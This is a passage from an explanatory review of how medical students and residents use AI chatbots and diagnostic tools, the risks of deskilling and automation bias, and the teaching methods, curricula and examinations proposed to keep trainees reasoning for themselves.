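| Malaysia (health sciences students) | 80.6% reported frequent practices involving AI | 96.8% had a positive attitude |
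| Nigeria | 44% reported using AI during clinical training | |
| Pakistan | | 68.7% supported AI's role in choosing healthcare interventions |

The table can't show that Austrian students use AI more than Nigerian students, because using it for an essay isn't comparable to using it for a patient on the ward. The Austrian students mostly asked AI to explain concepts or answer questions about medical content. A student who asks why a clot in the leg can end up in the lung is using the chatbot as a tutor and may reason better as a result. In another survey, by Shi and colleagues, students used AI about five times a week on average, and 90% used at least two platforms, but these figures reveal little about what the students asked it to do.

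Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez warn against treating any of these results as direct evidence of dependence or poorer reasoning. The closest evidence in their review is a study by Ejaz and colleagues, in which people who used AI more often reported slightly weaker critical thinking (a standardised coefficient of −0.21, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Yang and colleagues found the opposite in their Chinese students, but both studies relied on self-ratings. Weaker students may also turn to AI more often, which would produce Ejaz and colleagues' result even if AI did no harm.

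Reports of greater confidence are also weak evidence of skill, as the German rheumatology trial showed. In a study that Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez cite, 96% of medical students said the diagnostic tool Glass AI had increased their confidence in diagnosis.

Most medical students have had to teach themselves to use AI tools. KevinMD's *artificial intelligence in residency education and family medicine* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of more than 4,500 students at 192 medical schools, over 75% of whom had had no formal training in AI.

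Even a survey that asked students what they consult first might not show whether they use AI as a second opinion. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez define AI as the "first point of consultation" when a student turns to it before teachers, classmates, textbooks or a web search. That student may already have written a full differential and be using ChatGPT to check it, where an earlier student would have used a textbook.

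### An hour before the ward round

First-hand accounts can explain something surveys leave out: why a student who wants to learn would let a chatbot do the work. Ian Millstein gave one such account in *Artificial intelligence is changing how we learn medicine* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, September 2025). As a third-year student at Cooper University Hospital in Camden, New Jersey, he usually had about an hour between receiving his patients and presenting them on the nine o'clock ward round. In that hour he had to read several patients' records, talk to the patients and work out treatment plans. ChatGPT gave him fact sheets on their diseases, with things to look for on examination, tests to consider and questions he might face. Preparation that would have taken half an hour took minutes, and he spent some of the time he saved at the bedside.

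Half an hour was half the time Millstein had. Writing a differential for each of three patients, at ten minutes each, would take a student the same half hour. Millstein describes looking up conditions, not asking for a diagnosis, but a sheet that lists what to examine and which tests to order also replaces part of the student's reasoning. However, a student who spends the hour in reference books instead sees less of the patients.

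On rounds, the attending physician quizzes students on diseases and treatments, and their answers can affect their grades. One morning Millstein asked ChatGPT to predict the questions and skimmed its list. The attending then asked those questions almost word for word. Millstein answered correctly, but wondered afterward whether he had been well prepared or the AI had been good at predicting.

Students prepared for predictable questions long before ChatGPT, and he may well have learned something from the list. But the attending asks questions partly to find out what a student doesn't know, and a wrong answer would have given her something to teach. If wrong answers lower a student's grade, he has good reason to hide what he doesn't know, and a chatbot makes that easy.

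Qualified doctors are short of time too. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*, Joel Gordon, a family physician and the chief medical information officer at UW Health, compares the length of every patient's record to *Moby Dick*. Emergency doctors, who don't know the patient, have minutes to read it. Having an AI summarise the record seems sensible, and the doctor can still form her own diagnosis from the summary. But if the summary leaves out an operation the patient had last month, she starts her diagnosis without that information.

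The answer is also easy to get. Paul Sax, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital, told NBC that searching with OpenEvidence is "frictionless". A teacher is harder to reach. The KevinMD article is by a family physician who helps run a residency programme and set up a scheme for senior residents to teach junior ones because faculty were scarce, especially in rural and underserved places. Trainees there have the strongest reason to ask a chatbot, but also the fewest people to tell them when it is wrong. A student with several patients to present at nine lacks Abdulnour's experience and doesn't have time to check every word of an answer, as he did.

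Doctors can also lose access to AI. *Schooled by AI* (Yousry, 2026) describes a team of American residents on a mission trip in Uganda who lost power while they were relying on an AI tool. Nguyen and the two Ecuadorian authors had based their argument on this possibility. One power cut can't show how well residents in general would cope, but it shows that doctors trained in a rich country may need to work without AI sooner than they expect.

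### How often trainees ask AI first

Apparently nobody has published a count of how often trainees consult AI before forming their own assessment. Educators worry about this habit, but without a count it is impossible to tell whether one resident in twenty has it or most do.

The closest thing to a count of how often doctors consult AI before forming their own answer comes incidentally from Everett's trial, in which some of the 43 doctors told to answer first skipped that step. The doctors had volunteered, knew that researchers were recording them and had time set aside for the task. On a ward, with no instructions and less time, more doctors might skip it, though having a real patient in front of them might also make them think before they typed.

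Hospitals that build AI into their records could roughly estimate how often residents consult it before forming their own diagnosis by comparing when a resident first asked the AI about a patient with when she first saved a differential. This would overstate the problem, because doctors often have a diagnosis in mind long before they write it down, and it would miss anything a resident asked on her own phone. Researchers could fill part of this gap with a short message after a shift asking trainees whether they already had a leading diagnosis when they discussed their last patient with an AI. Some would give the answer they thought their teachers wanted, so the survey would have to be anonymous. Nonalgorithmic also suggests that researchers record how often clinicians check an answer against a source or their own reasoning, and whether they keep doing so as they come to trust the tool.

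## Teaching methods that keep trainees reasoning

A chatbot's records don't show whether a resident thought about a patient before she asked for a differential, but her supervisor can ask her. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a review by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 2025, turns that conversation into a teaching method. Abdulnour is the intensive-care physician who asked OpenEvidence about his patient's positive streptococcus test.

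Abdulnour and colleagues accept cognitive offloading when trainees leave rote work to AI, because it frees working memory for harder thinking. But trainees who let AI do the reasoning risk never learning to reason (never-skilling) or learning to do it wrong (mis-skilling). The researchers cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's wrong answers about clinical scenarios.

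### Questioning a trainee who has used AI

The method applies whenever a trainee gets a judgement from an AI and can't trace how the AI reached it, so that accepting it takes a "leap of faith". The supervisor uses that moment to make the trainee reason. The review calls the procedure DEFT-AI, and it adds a step about AI to an existing teaching framework called DEFT (Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback, Teaching). HealthManagement's summary, *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, describes what the supervisor does at each step:

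| Step | About the patient | About the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Asks how the trainee put the findings together and reached a differential | Asks which tool she used, what she typed, how she tested the answer and whether it changed her thinking |
| Evidence | Asks what supports and what contradicts each diagnosis | Asks how the AI might have reached its answer and where it is weak |
| Feedback | Asks what she missed, then comments | Asks how she could have used the AI better, then comments |
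| Teaching | Fills the gap in medical knowledge | Fills the gap in using and checking AI |
| AI recommendation | | Advises how she should use AI from now on |

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot about a breathless woman with a swollen calf and describes the case as pneumonia. The supervisor asks what she typed and learns that she included the patient's breathing and pulse but left out the calf. When he asks what counts against pneumonia, she sees that it doesn't explain the swelling. She had settled on pneumonia before she wrote the prompt, so the chatbot never received the finding that mattered. The supervisor might teach her about clots and recommend that she show him her full findings before she next consults the chatbot.

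Descriptions of DEFT-AI differ on when the trainee must commit to a diagnosis. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, trainees have to state their own diagnosis before they review the AI's. In HealthManagement's account, the supervisor asks after the AI has been used whether it influenced, replaced or supplemented the trainee's reasoning. By then the trainee may have built an argument to fit the AI's answer, as Kempt and Nagel feared. A supervisor can guard against this by asking for a note the trainee wrote before seeing that answer, or by having her present some cases without AI, which the review also suggests.

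Ward rounds rarely leave time for all five steps. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for hospital doctors who teach, reduces them to three questions: what the trainee asked the AI, how she verified the answer, and how it changed her thinking. The slides allow three minutes for each presentation, or half an hour for ten patients. All three questions are about the AI, so they work only if the trainee has already reasoned for herself. Ochsner therefore combines them with a rule that trainees commit to an answer before they consult the AI.

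Supervisors may know the tools less well than trainees do. UCSF's *Latest Publications on AI in Medical Education* (2025) accepts this and expects teachers to learn alongside their students. El Tarhouny and Farghaly warn that this gap can complicate assessment and make teachers poorer role models. But a supervisor who has never opened a chatbot can still ask every question in the patient column. For the other questions, she can ask to see the trainee's conversation with the chatbot. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes that supervisors periodically read trainees' AI logs.

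Trainees are harder to supervise when the patient is complicated. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) describes a hypothetical emergency resident who asks an AI about a young patient with weeks of fever, a rash and pain that moves from joint to joint. She has never seen anything like it, and her supervisor may not have either. Hunton and colleagues point out that the chatbot has also replaced a conversation with a colleague, whose raised eyebrow might have made her think again. The supervisor's questions can show that neither of them knows enough and that they need a guideline or a specialist.

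DEFT-AI rests on expert opinion. There seems to be no trial that compared trainees who learned this way with trainees who didn't.

### Dividing the work or sharing it

Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work, so it stays clear which parts the human did. For example, a doctor might diagnose a patient herself and let the AI draft the patient's leaflet. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout, prompting it, correcting it and refining the result until their contributions can't be separated. The review advises trainees to work as centaurs when a task is risky or uncertain, and as cyborgs when it is well defined and low-risk. A competent doctor should be able to switch between the two, and to work without AI.

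To follow this advice, a trainee has to know how risky a task is before she starts. The breathless woman might look like she is having a panic attack, and a beginner could easily treat her as low-risk. It is safer for the supervisor to decide which kinds of task trainees can delegate to AI, and to have them always make the first diagnosis themselves. Even tasks that look routine can affect the diagnosis. Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), a summary of the review for psychologists, lists summarising session notes as a task to delegate, but in a hospital a summary can leave out the most important fact.

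The distinction also rests on expert opinion, and a cyborg who questions the AI closely may still reason harder than a careless centaur.

Other methods aim at particular failures, and most have no better support:

| Method | Failure it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a differential before opening the AI | Anchoring, never-skilling | Expert opinion on learning; no clear gain in accuracy in one trial |
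| Regular cases without AI | Deskilling, never-skilling | Expert opinion, by analogy with aviation |
| Critique of AI answers with planted errors | Automation bias, mis-skilling | Expert opinion |
| AI only after basic competence | Never-skilling | Expert opinion |
| AI that asks questions or criticises | Cognitive offloading | Expert opinion in medicine; one experiment in school mathematics |
| Software that delays or withholds its answer | Automation bias, anchoring | Experiments with mixed results |

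### Writing a differential first

*Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* sums up the method as "think first, consult afterward, and always criticize". Before consulting the AI, the trainee writes down her leading diagnosis, the alternatives, the bodily mechanism that would explain the findings, and a first plan. She then compares the AI's answer with hers and justifies any changes. Including the mechanism is useful because it is harder to invent than a label. Someone who writes "clot in the lung" must also explain how a clot would produce a fast pulse and a swollen calf.

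Vaishya and Vaish recommend the same order for trainee surgeons and afterwards ask them what the AI added and where it might be wrong. They would assess how well the trainee justifies her decision, not whether she agrees with the AI. A trainee who disagrees for good reasons may be more competent than one who agrees without understanding why.

Ferreira, Menezes and colleagues, in *Medicine Beyond Machines*, also advise doctors to delay consulting AI during the first assessment so that they keep practising observation and inference. None of these papers tests its proposal. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* calls its rule a hypothesis. The trial by Everett's team compared doctors consulting AI before and after making their own assessment, but it measured accuracy, not learning.

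### A constructed case of chest pain

In this hypothetical case, a medical student in an emergency department sees a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure whose chest began to hurt an hour ago. His first ECG is normal and a nurse has already taken blood, so after examining him the student can spend five minutes writing down three possible diagnoses without delaying his care. She puts heart attack first, because of his age and because an early ECG can be normal. She puts a clot in the lung second, because he is slightly breathless, and acid reflux third, because he has just eaten a large meal.

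She then opens a new chat and enters the history, the examination and the ECG result, but not her list. The AI's three leading diagnoses are heart attack, aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). She sets the lists side by side and writes down what would confirm or rule out each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Student | AI | What would settle it |
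|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Yes | Yes | Repeated ECGs and blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle |
| Aortic dissection | No | Yes | A CT scan of the aorta, urgently if the pain was sudden or the blood pressure differs between his arms |
| Pericarditis | No | Yes | Pain that eases when he leans forward, with typical changes on the ECG |
| Clot in the lung | Yes | No | A CT scan of the arteries in the lungs |
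| Acid reflux | Yes | No | Nothing at the bedside, so the dangerous causes come first |

The student goes back to the patient. He tells her that the pain was at its worst within seconds and has since moved to between his shoulder blades. Leaning forward makes no difference. His systolic blood pressure is 164 in the right arm and 128 in the left. She goes straight to her supervisor, who arranges an urgent scan.

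While they wait, the supervisor asks what changed and why. The student now puts dissection first because of the sudden start, the patient's back pain and his unequal blood pressures. She missed it because she had asked where the pain was but not how it began. She still thinks the AI was wrong to rank pericarditis so high, since neither the pain nor the ECG fits. Heart attack stays on her list, partly because a tear in the aorta can block the arteries that supply the heart. She had planned to give blood thinners for a heart attack or a clot, but now wants to wait for the scan, because the drugs could worsen bleeding from a tear.

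The supervisor then asks what she would have done if the two pressures had been equal. She answers that she would still want the scan, because many patients with a dissection have no such difference.

If she had read the AI's list first, she might have asked the same questions and got the patient the same scan just as soon. But she wouldn't have known that she would have missed the dissection on her own. She learned from her own list which question to ask the next patient with chest pain.

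Writing the list can become automatic. By her twentieth patient with chest pain, the student may write "heart attack, clot, reflux" without thinking and wait for the AI to do better. In the German rheumatology trial, some students who wrote an answer first still gave up a correct diagnosis. A supervisor can spot the habit when the same three diagnoses appear for every patient. She can also ask for full lists for only one or two patients a day and discuss those properly.

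In this case the AI flagged something the student had missed. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which the reverse may be true. A student wants to send home a 52-year-old woman whose chest pain is sharp, changes with her position and returns when he presses on the spot. Her ECG is normal. The hospital's risk software classes her as intermediate risk and recommends admission, based on little more than the words "chest pain".

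Heslin's method for handling disagreements between a student and the software, SEED, has four stages called Surface, Explore, Evaluate and Decide. The supervisor first has the student state both views, then asks which findings he relied on and which the software used. They compare what could happen if either view is wrong, and the student says what would change his mind. Finally, he explains how he would document the decision, what he would tell the patient and how he would follow up. SEED is useful because the student and the software may disagree when they have different information, even if both reasoned well. Heslin leaves testing the method to future work.

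### Regular cases without AI

Airlines dealt with automation much earlier. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, by clinicians and aviation experts, describes how a senior pilot called younger colleagues "children of the magenta line", after the computer-drawn route on their displays. These pilots were so used to following the line that they lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. Airlines now encourage pilots to fly manually on routine flights when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots must also practise in simulators, and the European Union requires 48 hours every three years.

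The article proposes a minimum amount of unaided practice for doctors too. A hospital would have them assess some cases without AI and use the results to check whether their skills were slipping. Vaishya and Vaish suggest AI-free case conferences, trauma assessments and surgical planning exercises. El Tarhouny and Farghaly want practice sessions without any digital aids, and accept that these will bring some inefficiency and risk.

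On a real ward, patients would bear that risk. A supervisor can reduce it by choosing stable patients and by reading the AI's answer while the trainee works without it. If the AI has flagged something dangerous, she can step in.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft are standardised, unlike patients, and aviation has stronger central regulators. Pilots also find out quickly when they have landed badly, while doctors may never hear that a diagnosis was wrong. Manual practice hasn't solved the problem in aviation, either. In 2013, long after the main reforms, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set the automatic throttle wrongly, trusted it to control their speed and crashed at San Francisco.

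The Polish colonoscopy study raises a more serious doubt about these proposals. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, far more unaided practice than any of these proposals is likely to require, but their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the fall, practising without AI isn't enough to preserve a skill, and doctors probably also need someone to tell them what they missed.

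*Flight rules for clinical AI* also suggests "surprise breaks" from AI to test whether doctors can work safely without it. These would show how a team copes with a power cut, but they are less suitable for measuring a trainee's skill because the surprise itself may lower her score.

### Finding planted errors

Another method is to give students an AI answer that contains mistakes and ask them to find and explain them. *The Real Risk*, from the Virginia Tech Carilion medical school in the US, recommends such exercises. It draws on an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that argues general warnings don't prevent automation bias. Vicente and Matute's mixed results with such a warning mostly support this claim.

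*From authoring to editing* applies the method to AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the doctor's note. Students interview a simulated patient while the scribe is running, then check its note for errors, omissions and invented details. They are well placed to do this because they can compare the note with their memory of the interview. A student checking a chatbot's differential has no such memory and must work out what the list should contain.

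Researchers have often planted errors to measure how far doctors follow wrong advice, but no trial appears to have tested whether finding planted errors makes trainees better at noticing real ones. Wrong advice still did harm after the Pakistani physicians took a course on judging AI output. Older attempts to train doctors out of their own biases had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training helped mental health professionals make fewer errors on vignettes about bipolar disorder in children. In another study, medical students who had learned strategies for catching biased thinking made as many diagnostic errors as before.

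Teachers should mix in correct answers and score students on both, so that students can't do well by distrusting everything. They could also collect real mistakes from the hospital's own AI, because invented ones may be easier to spot. No choice of cases can change the fact that students know they are looking for errors during the exercise, whereas nobody will remind them to look on a busy ward.

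### Access after basic competence

Residents at Virginia Tech Carilion must write their own notes for six months and then pass a review of them with a faculty mentor before they may use AI scribes. *The Real Risk* leaves open whether six months is enough and gives no results from the rule. The review is probably more useful than the six months of writing, since a resident can write poor notes for that long, but only if the mentor asks how she reached her conclusions and doesn't just judge how well the notes are written.

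*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes applying the same principle to AI in clinical care generally. This targets never-skilling directly, but the Chinese lung-scan experiments suggest that beginners with no other source of correction would lose a tool that could correct them. The rule is much easier to enforce for a scribe, which the hospital controls, than for a chatbot on a resident's phone. Deciding when in a degree or residency to end the restrictions is a separate question for whole programmes.

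### AI that asks questions or criticises

A chatbot can also take the supervisor's role, and unlike a supervisor, it is available at any hour. In an example from Ochsner's slides, a student tells an AI tutor that a patient has chest pain and that she suspects a heart attack. The tutor asks which features made her think so and which two findings would lower her suspicion, without confirming or correcting her. Once she has listed three possible diagnoses, it asks which one would kill the patient fastest if she missed it.

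The Hospitalist's *Curriculum and Educational Implications of AI* favors using AI as a "friendly adversary". The trainee asks the AI to prove her thinking wrong and to point out any biases in it. After it answers, she asks herself whether she trusts the answer and, if it was right, whether she resisted it.

In medicine, the case for chatbots that question trainees rests on expert opinion. The closest test is the Turkish mathematics experiment, in which the AI tutor that gave hints did less harm than ordinary ChatGPT but taught students no more than textbooks did.

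An AI has to see a trainee's diagnosis to criticize it, so the trainee should ask for criticism only after the AI has given its own list of possible diagnoses. A chatbot told to prove her wrong may also produce a fluent objection to a correct diagnosis, so she needs to check each objection against the patient's findings. When an AI tutor withholds the answer, she should expect to be tempted to get it from another chatbot, which is usually one browser tab away.

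### Software that delays or withholds its answer

Software can enforce some of this by changing when the AI's answer appears. Psychologists call such measures "cognitive forcing functions". They interrupt a quick judgement and make a person think. Medicine used them long before LLMs, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", when a team stops to reconsider. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

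They recruited 199 people online, not clinicians, and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that tasted similar but contained few. A simulated AI, sometimes wrong, suggested replacements with reasons. One group had no AI, and two groups saw its suggestion at once, in one case with a note when the AI was uncertain. The other three groups each had a forcing function:

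- "Update" participants chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- "Wait" participants watched a message for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- "On demand" participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing functions than when they saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, but they still followed some that they would have avoided without AI. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, which is a problem for hospitals that want trainees to use such software willingly. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If trainees respond in the same way, those who enjoy it less will benefit less, even though they need more help.

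According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Buçinca's forcing functions also made people less willing to accept the AI's correct suggestions, a drawback that matters more as the AI gets better.

Tests closer to medicine have had different results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, which fits what Buçinca and colleagues found.

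Withholding only the recommendation may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, their choices stayed unbiased. For a patient with chest pain, the equivalent might be software that marks the unequal blood pressures without naming a dissection, so the student still has to work out what they mean. But the experiment concerned prejudice in a choice between two options, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

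None of these experiments tested whether people reasoned better later, without the software. A hospital could still hide the AI's list until a trainee has entered a differential, as Kempt and Nagel suggested. The software can check that the trainee has typed something, but unless a supervisor reads the entries, trainees in a hurry will soon learn that "chest pain, cause unclear" is enough to reveal the list.

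## Curricula, examinations and hospital rules

A supervisor can tell whether a trainee wrote a real differential or just typed a few words to unlock the AI's list. But a resident works under dozens of supervisors, and some will never check. So whether trainees keep reasoning for themselves also depends on what their school teaches and examines and how their hospital sets up its AI.

### What schools have introduced

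American medical schools range from offering optional lectures on AI to requiring courses, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Stanford has required all its medical and physician assistant students to take a course on AI since autumn 2025. Stanford Medicine's *Paging Dr. Algorithm* lists four subjects: how different kinds of AI work, how clinicians can use them, the ethical and legal issues, and how to evaluate what an AI produces. To evaluate AI, students apply statistics they already learn for blood tests and scans. Besides sensitivity, these include specificity, the share of people without a disease whom the AI correctly clears.

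Two Stanford tools leave the reasoning to the student. In Clinical Mind AI, the student interviews a chatbot patient aloud, and the software tells her which questions she should have asked. AI Clinical Coach listens while a student presents a real case to a teacher, then reports whether she reached the correct diagnosis and used all the relevant information. A small group of students has tried Clinical Mind AI, but Stanford's article gives no figures on whether their diagnoses improved afterwards.

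Stanford Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, last updated in August 2025, holds students accountable for showing clinical skills and reasoning without AI. It bans AI from closed-book examinations unless the instructor allows it, and discourages it whenever teachers are assessing a student's own knowledge. Students also should not use AI to write clinical notes unless their clerkship permits it or the hospital's record system supports the tool. The exception for supported tools could become large as more hospitals add AI scribes to their record systems. The policy does not instruct students to reason about a patient before consulting AI.

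Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine in New Jersey is still deciding when to introduce AI. Charles Binkley, who directs AI ethics and quality at its parent hospital group, told Becker's that an AI scribe should not write a student's first clinical note, because writing the note helps the student learn to reason. He did not say how many notes students should write themselves, whereas Virginia Tech Carilion makes its residents write their own for six months. Hackensack Meridian also teaches students to examine what goes into tools such as OpenEvidence and to judge how far to trust them, and it trains teachers to supervise this. A task force that includes clinicians, students and former students is working out what competence with AI means and how to measure it.

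Elsewhere, individual teachers have made their own rules. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) describes a professor at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. Another, at the University of Georgia, has written guidance telling students to use their brain first and check AI second. This is the rule about thinking first, but a student's next course may not have it.

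*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) describes a phased training programme proposed by Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore. Students would first have to show that they can reason independently, then use AI in exercises where they find and correct its errors. After that, they would work with it on clinical problems and learn when to trust it. Cottingham does not report that Duke-NUS has adopted the proposal by Liu's team.

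India's National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences has launched programmes in which postgraduate trainees use AI tools and evaluate them critically, according to Deccan Herald's *Eduverse India*. Trainees learn, for example, to check whether a model built on data from Western patients is accurate for Indian ones. The newspaper calls treating AI as a second opinion a "core professional competency". A newspaper feature is weaker evidence of what trainees do than a syllabus or an examination paper would be.

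### When students should start

Laurah Turner, an associate dean at the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, favours an early start. Her team built the basis of its first AI tool in one weekend, and by autumn 2022 the tool was ready for a course on clinical skills. The college's students now do exercises with AI from their first year through to their hospital placements. When teachers complained that students were submitting reflective essays written by ChatGPT, Turner adapted an AI coach to guide students through the reflection step by step instead of banning ChatGPT. She is still reviewing the results.

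Aditya Narayan, a Stanford student, also argues for starting early, because much of what he learned in two years of classes did not carry over to the wards. A first-year student who has to memorise the causes of high potassium could ask a chatbot for patients who have it: one who missed a dialysis session, one whose injured muscle is breaking down, and a child whose adrenal glands don't make enough hormones. This would let her practise connecting causes with patients long before she met any.

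Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education* that trainees need to develop their own differential diagnosis before an AI presents one, and to learn to write a note before they use an AI scribe. A tool that suits a practising doctor may be wrong for a trainee, because the doctor has already learned to do the work that the tool replaces.

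The two sides disagree less than it seems because they are mostly discussing different uses. Narayan wants AI to supply patients for students to diagnose. Wachter objects to AI supplying the diagnosis, but he recommends it for coaching, for instance before a student's first conversation with a dying patient about resuscitation. A school could introduce AI-supplied patients in the first year and postpone AI-supplied diagnoses.

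They do conflict over general tools. Stanford Medicine's *Resources and Tools* lists a September 2025 session in which first-year students tried OpenEvidence and other AI tools. Liu would presumably want them to be able to reason without OpenEvidence before using it on patients. The experiments don't settle the matter. Chinese students with no experience reading scans learned more with AI, while Turkish school students learned less with ordinary ChatGPT. Turner says nobody has yet compared the approaches directly.

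Another practical problem with delay is that, as Binkley points out, hospitals won't wait for medical schools to teach AI. If a school postpones its lessons until the third year, its students, who have had ChatGPT since before they enrolled, will already have learned to use it without a teacher. So it makes sense to teach early how AI goes wrong, and to withhold only its answers about the patients students are supposed to diagnose.

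Liu's first phase also needs a way to decide when a student can reason independently. A single pass mark for all of medicine would be too crude, because a student may reason well about chest pain but poorly about a child's rash. Schools could instead lift the restriction for one kind of problem at a time, just as they already let trainees perform some procedures alone but not others.

### Which skills to keep

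Every hour spent teaching AI has to come from elsewhere in the curriculum. Wachter says the hardest question is what to remove. He doubts that students need to memorise the Krebs cycle (the reactions by which cells extract energy from food) or the mechanisms of ten seizure drugs. He would keep diagnosis and diagnostic reasoning, "at least for now". For example, he says a student must know to ask a breathless patient about swelling in the legs.

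Lloyd Minor, the dean of Stanford's medical school, makes a similar distinction. He told WBUR that his generation had to memorise how many milligrams of each drug to give per kilogram, which he called "ridiculous" and which led to errors. Software now calculates many doses and warns of dangerous combinations. But Stanford has not cut back the medical knowledge it teaches, because doctors need it to question a model. Natalie Pageler, a paediatrician at Stanford, gives the example of admission orders, the instructions for treating a newly admitted patient. Residents used to write them from scratch. Now they edit ready-made sets, and they learn what each part is for so that they can tell when one is wrong.

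Schroeder (2026), in *AI is changing medicine. Medical education must change, too*, wants medical schools to teach less memorisation and more empathy. He notes that patients of more empathetic physicians have better outcomes in some conditions. That is a correlation, and doctors may find it easier to show empathy to patients who are doing well. A stronger reason to teach doctors to talk to patients is that most of the findings in a differential come from conversation. For example, a man who feels rushed may never mention that his chest pain peaked within seconds.

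Memorised facts are harder to separate from reasoning than these proposals suggest. Wachter's question about swollen legs makes sense only to someone who knows how the legs and lungs can be connected. For example, a clot can travel from the legs to the lungs, or a failing heart can let fluid build up in both. A student could memorise the question, but without knowing the mechanisms she couldn't work out what to ask a breathless patient who had just broken a thigh bone or flown in from Sydney. A reasonable test for each topic is whether a doctor who had never learned it would overlook something in a patient or in an AI's answer. The causes of breathlessness would pass that test, but the Krebs cycle usually wouldn't.

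TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes the most radical position, a *JAMA* viewpoint from August 2026. It argues that for the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone will probably give better care than physicians alone or physicians with AI. Its authors expect AI to be ready for such work in "maybe many" settings by 2030, when a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 would graduate. They include ethics and policy researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, the chief executive of Curai Health and the investor Vinod Khosla, and the last two could profit if the prediction is right.

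They argue in part that AI will widen the gap by weakening physicians' skills. That prediction can't justify giving up on teaching the skills, since teaching could help prevent the loss. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability rather than capability should govern how AI enters training, and that schools should protect time for practice without AI. This is close to Kempt and Nagel's argument from responsibility. The American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society take a position between the two. Their framework keeps clinical judgement among the physician's duties but does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today.

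Wachter discussed the question at AAMC's annual meeting on 7 November 2026 with Marc Triola, senior associate dean for medical education at NYU Grossman School of Medicine, and Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health. According to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*, the three urged school leaders to quickly change what they teach and how, with a focus on the skills that only human physicians have. Singhal's employer gains when schools adopt AI, so his support for rapid change carries less weight than the educators'. The advice does not specify whether diagnosis is one of those skills. Before the meeting, Wachter had said that students must still master diagnosis, whether or not an AI can do it too.

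### Examinations that reveal skipped reasoning

A school has to examine students without AI to find out who has learned to diagnose, and with AI to find out who would accept a chatbot's errors. Wachter would first find out what students can do alone and then gradually let them use AI as a copilot, which suggests giving separate marks for work done with and without AI.

An editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* from December 2025 recommends supervised stations and grading students' reasoning as well as their answers. In a station, an examiner watches a student with a patient or an actor playing one. Suppose the actor plays a breathless woman who mentions her sore calf only if someone asks about her legs. The student leaves her phone outside, takes the history, and gives three diagnoses with reasons. The examiner records a mark before showing her an AI's answer, so the AI can't improve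 that mark. The AI's answer puts pneumonia first and omits a clot. The examiner asks whether the student accepts it and gives a second mark for her response.

The examiner can grade the reasoning by adding a finding, such as a high fever, and asking the candidate how it changes her ranking of possible diagnoses. A written explanation done at home would be much less useful because the candidate could have an AI write it, and o1-preview explained its reasoning better than doctors did in the Boston study.

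Here are invented results for two students. Each student diagnosed 20 cases with AI and 20 different cases of equal difficulty without it, and an examiner graded their reasoning on the unaided cases. Each student then judged ten AI answers, five of which were wrong.

| Part of the examination | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with AI, out of 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Correct diagnoses without AI, out of 20 | 14 | 8 |
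| Marks for unaided reasoning, out of 20 | 15 | 7 |
| Right AI answers accepted, out of 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected, out of 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both students score 17 with AI. If the AI alone would also have scored 17, Student B might have copied every answer. Without the AI, she gets fewer than half the cases right. She also accepts nine of the ten AI answers, including four of the five wrong ones, so she will do well only as long as the AI does. Liu's team would call this a calibration deficit, meaning that a learner doesn't know when to trust the AI and when to check it.

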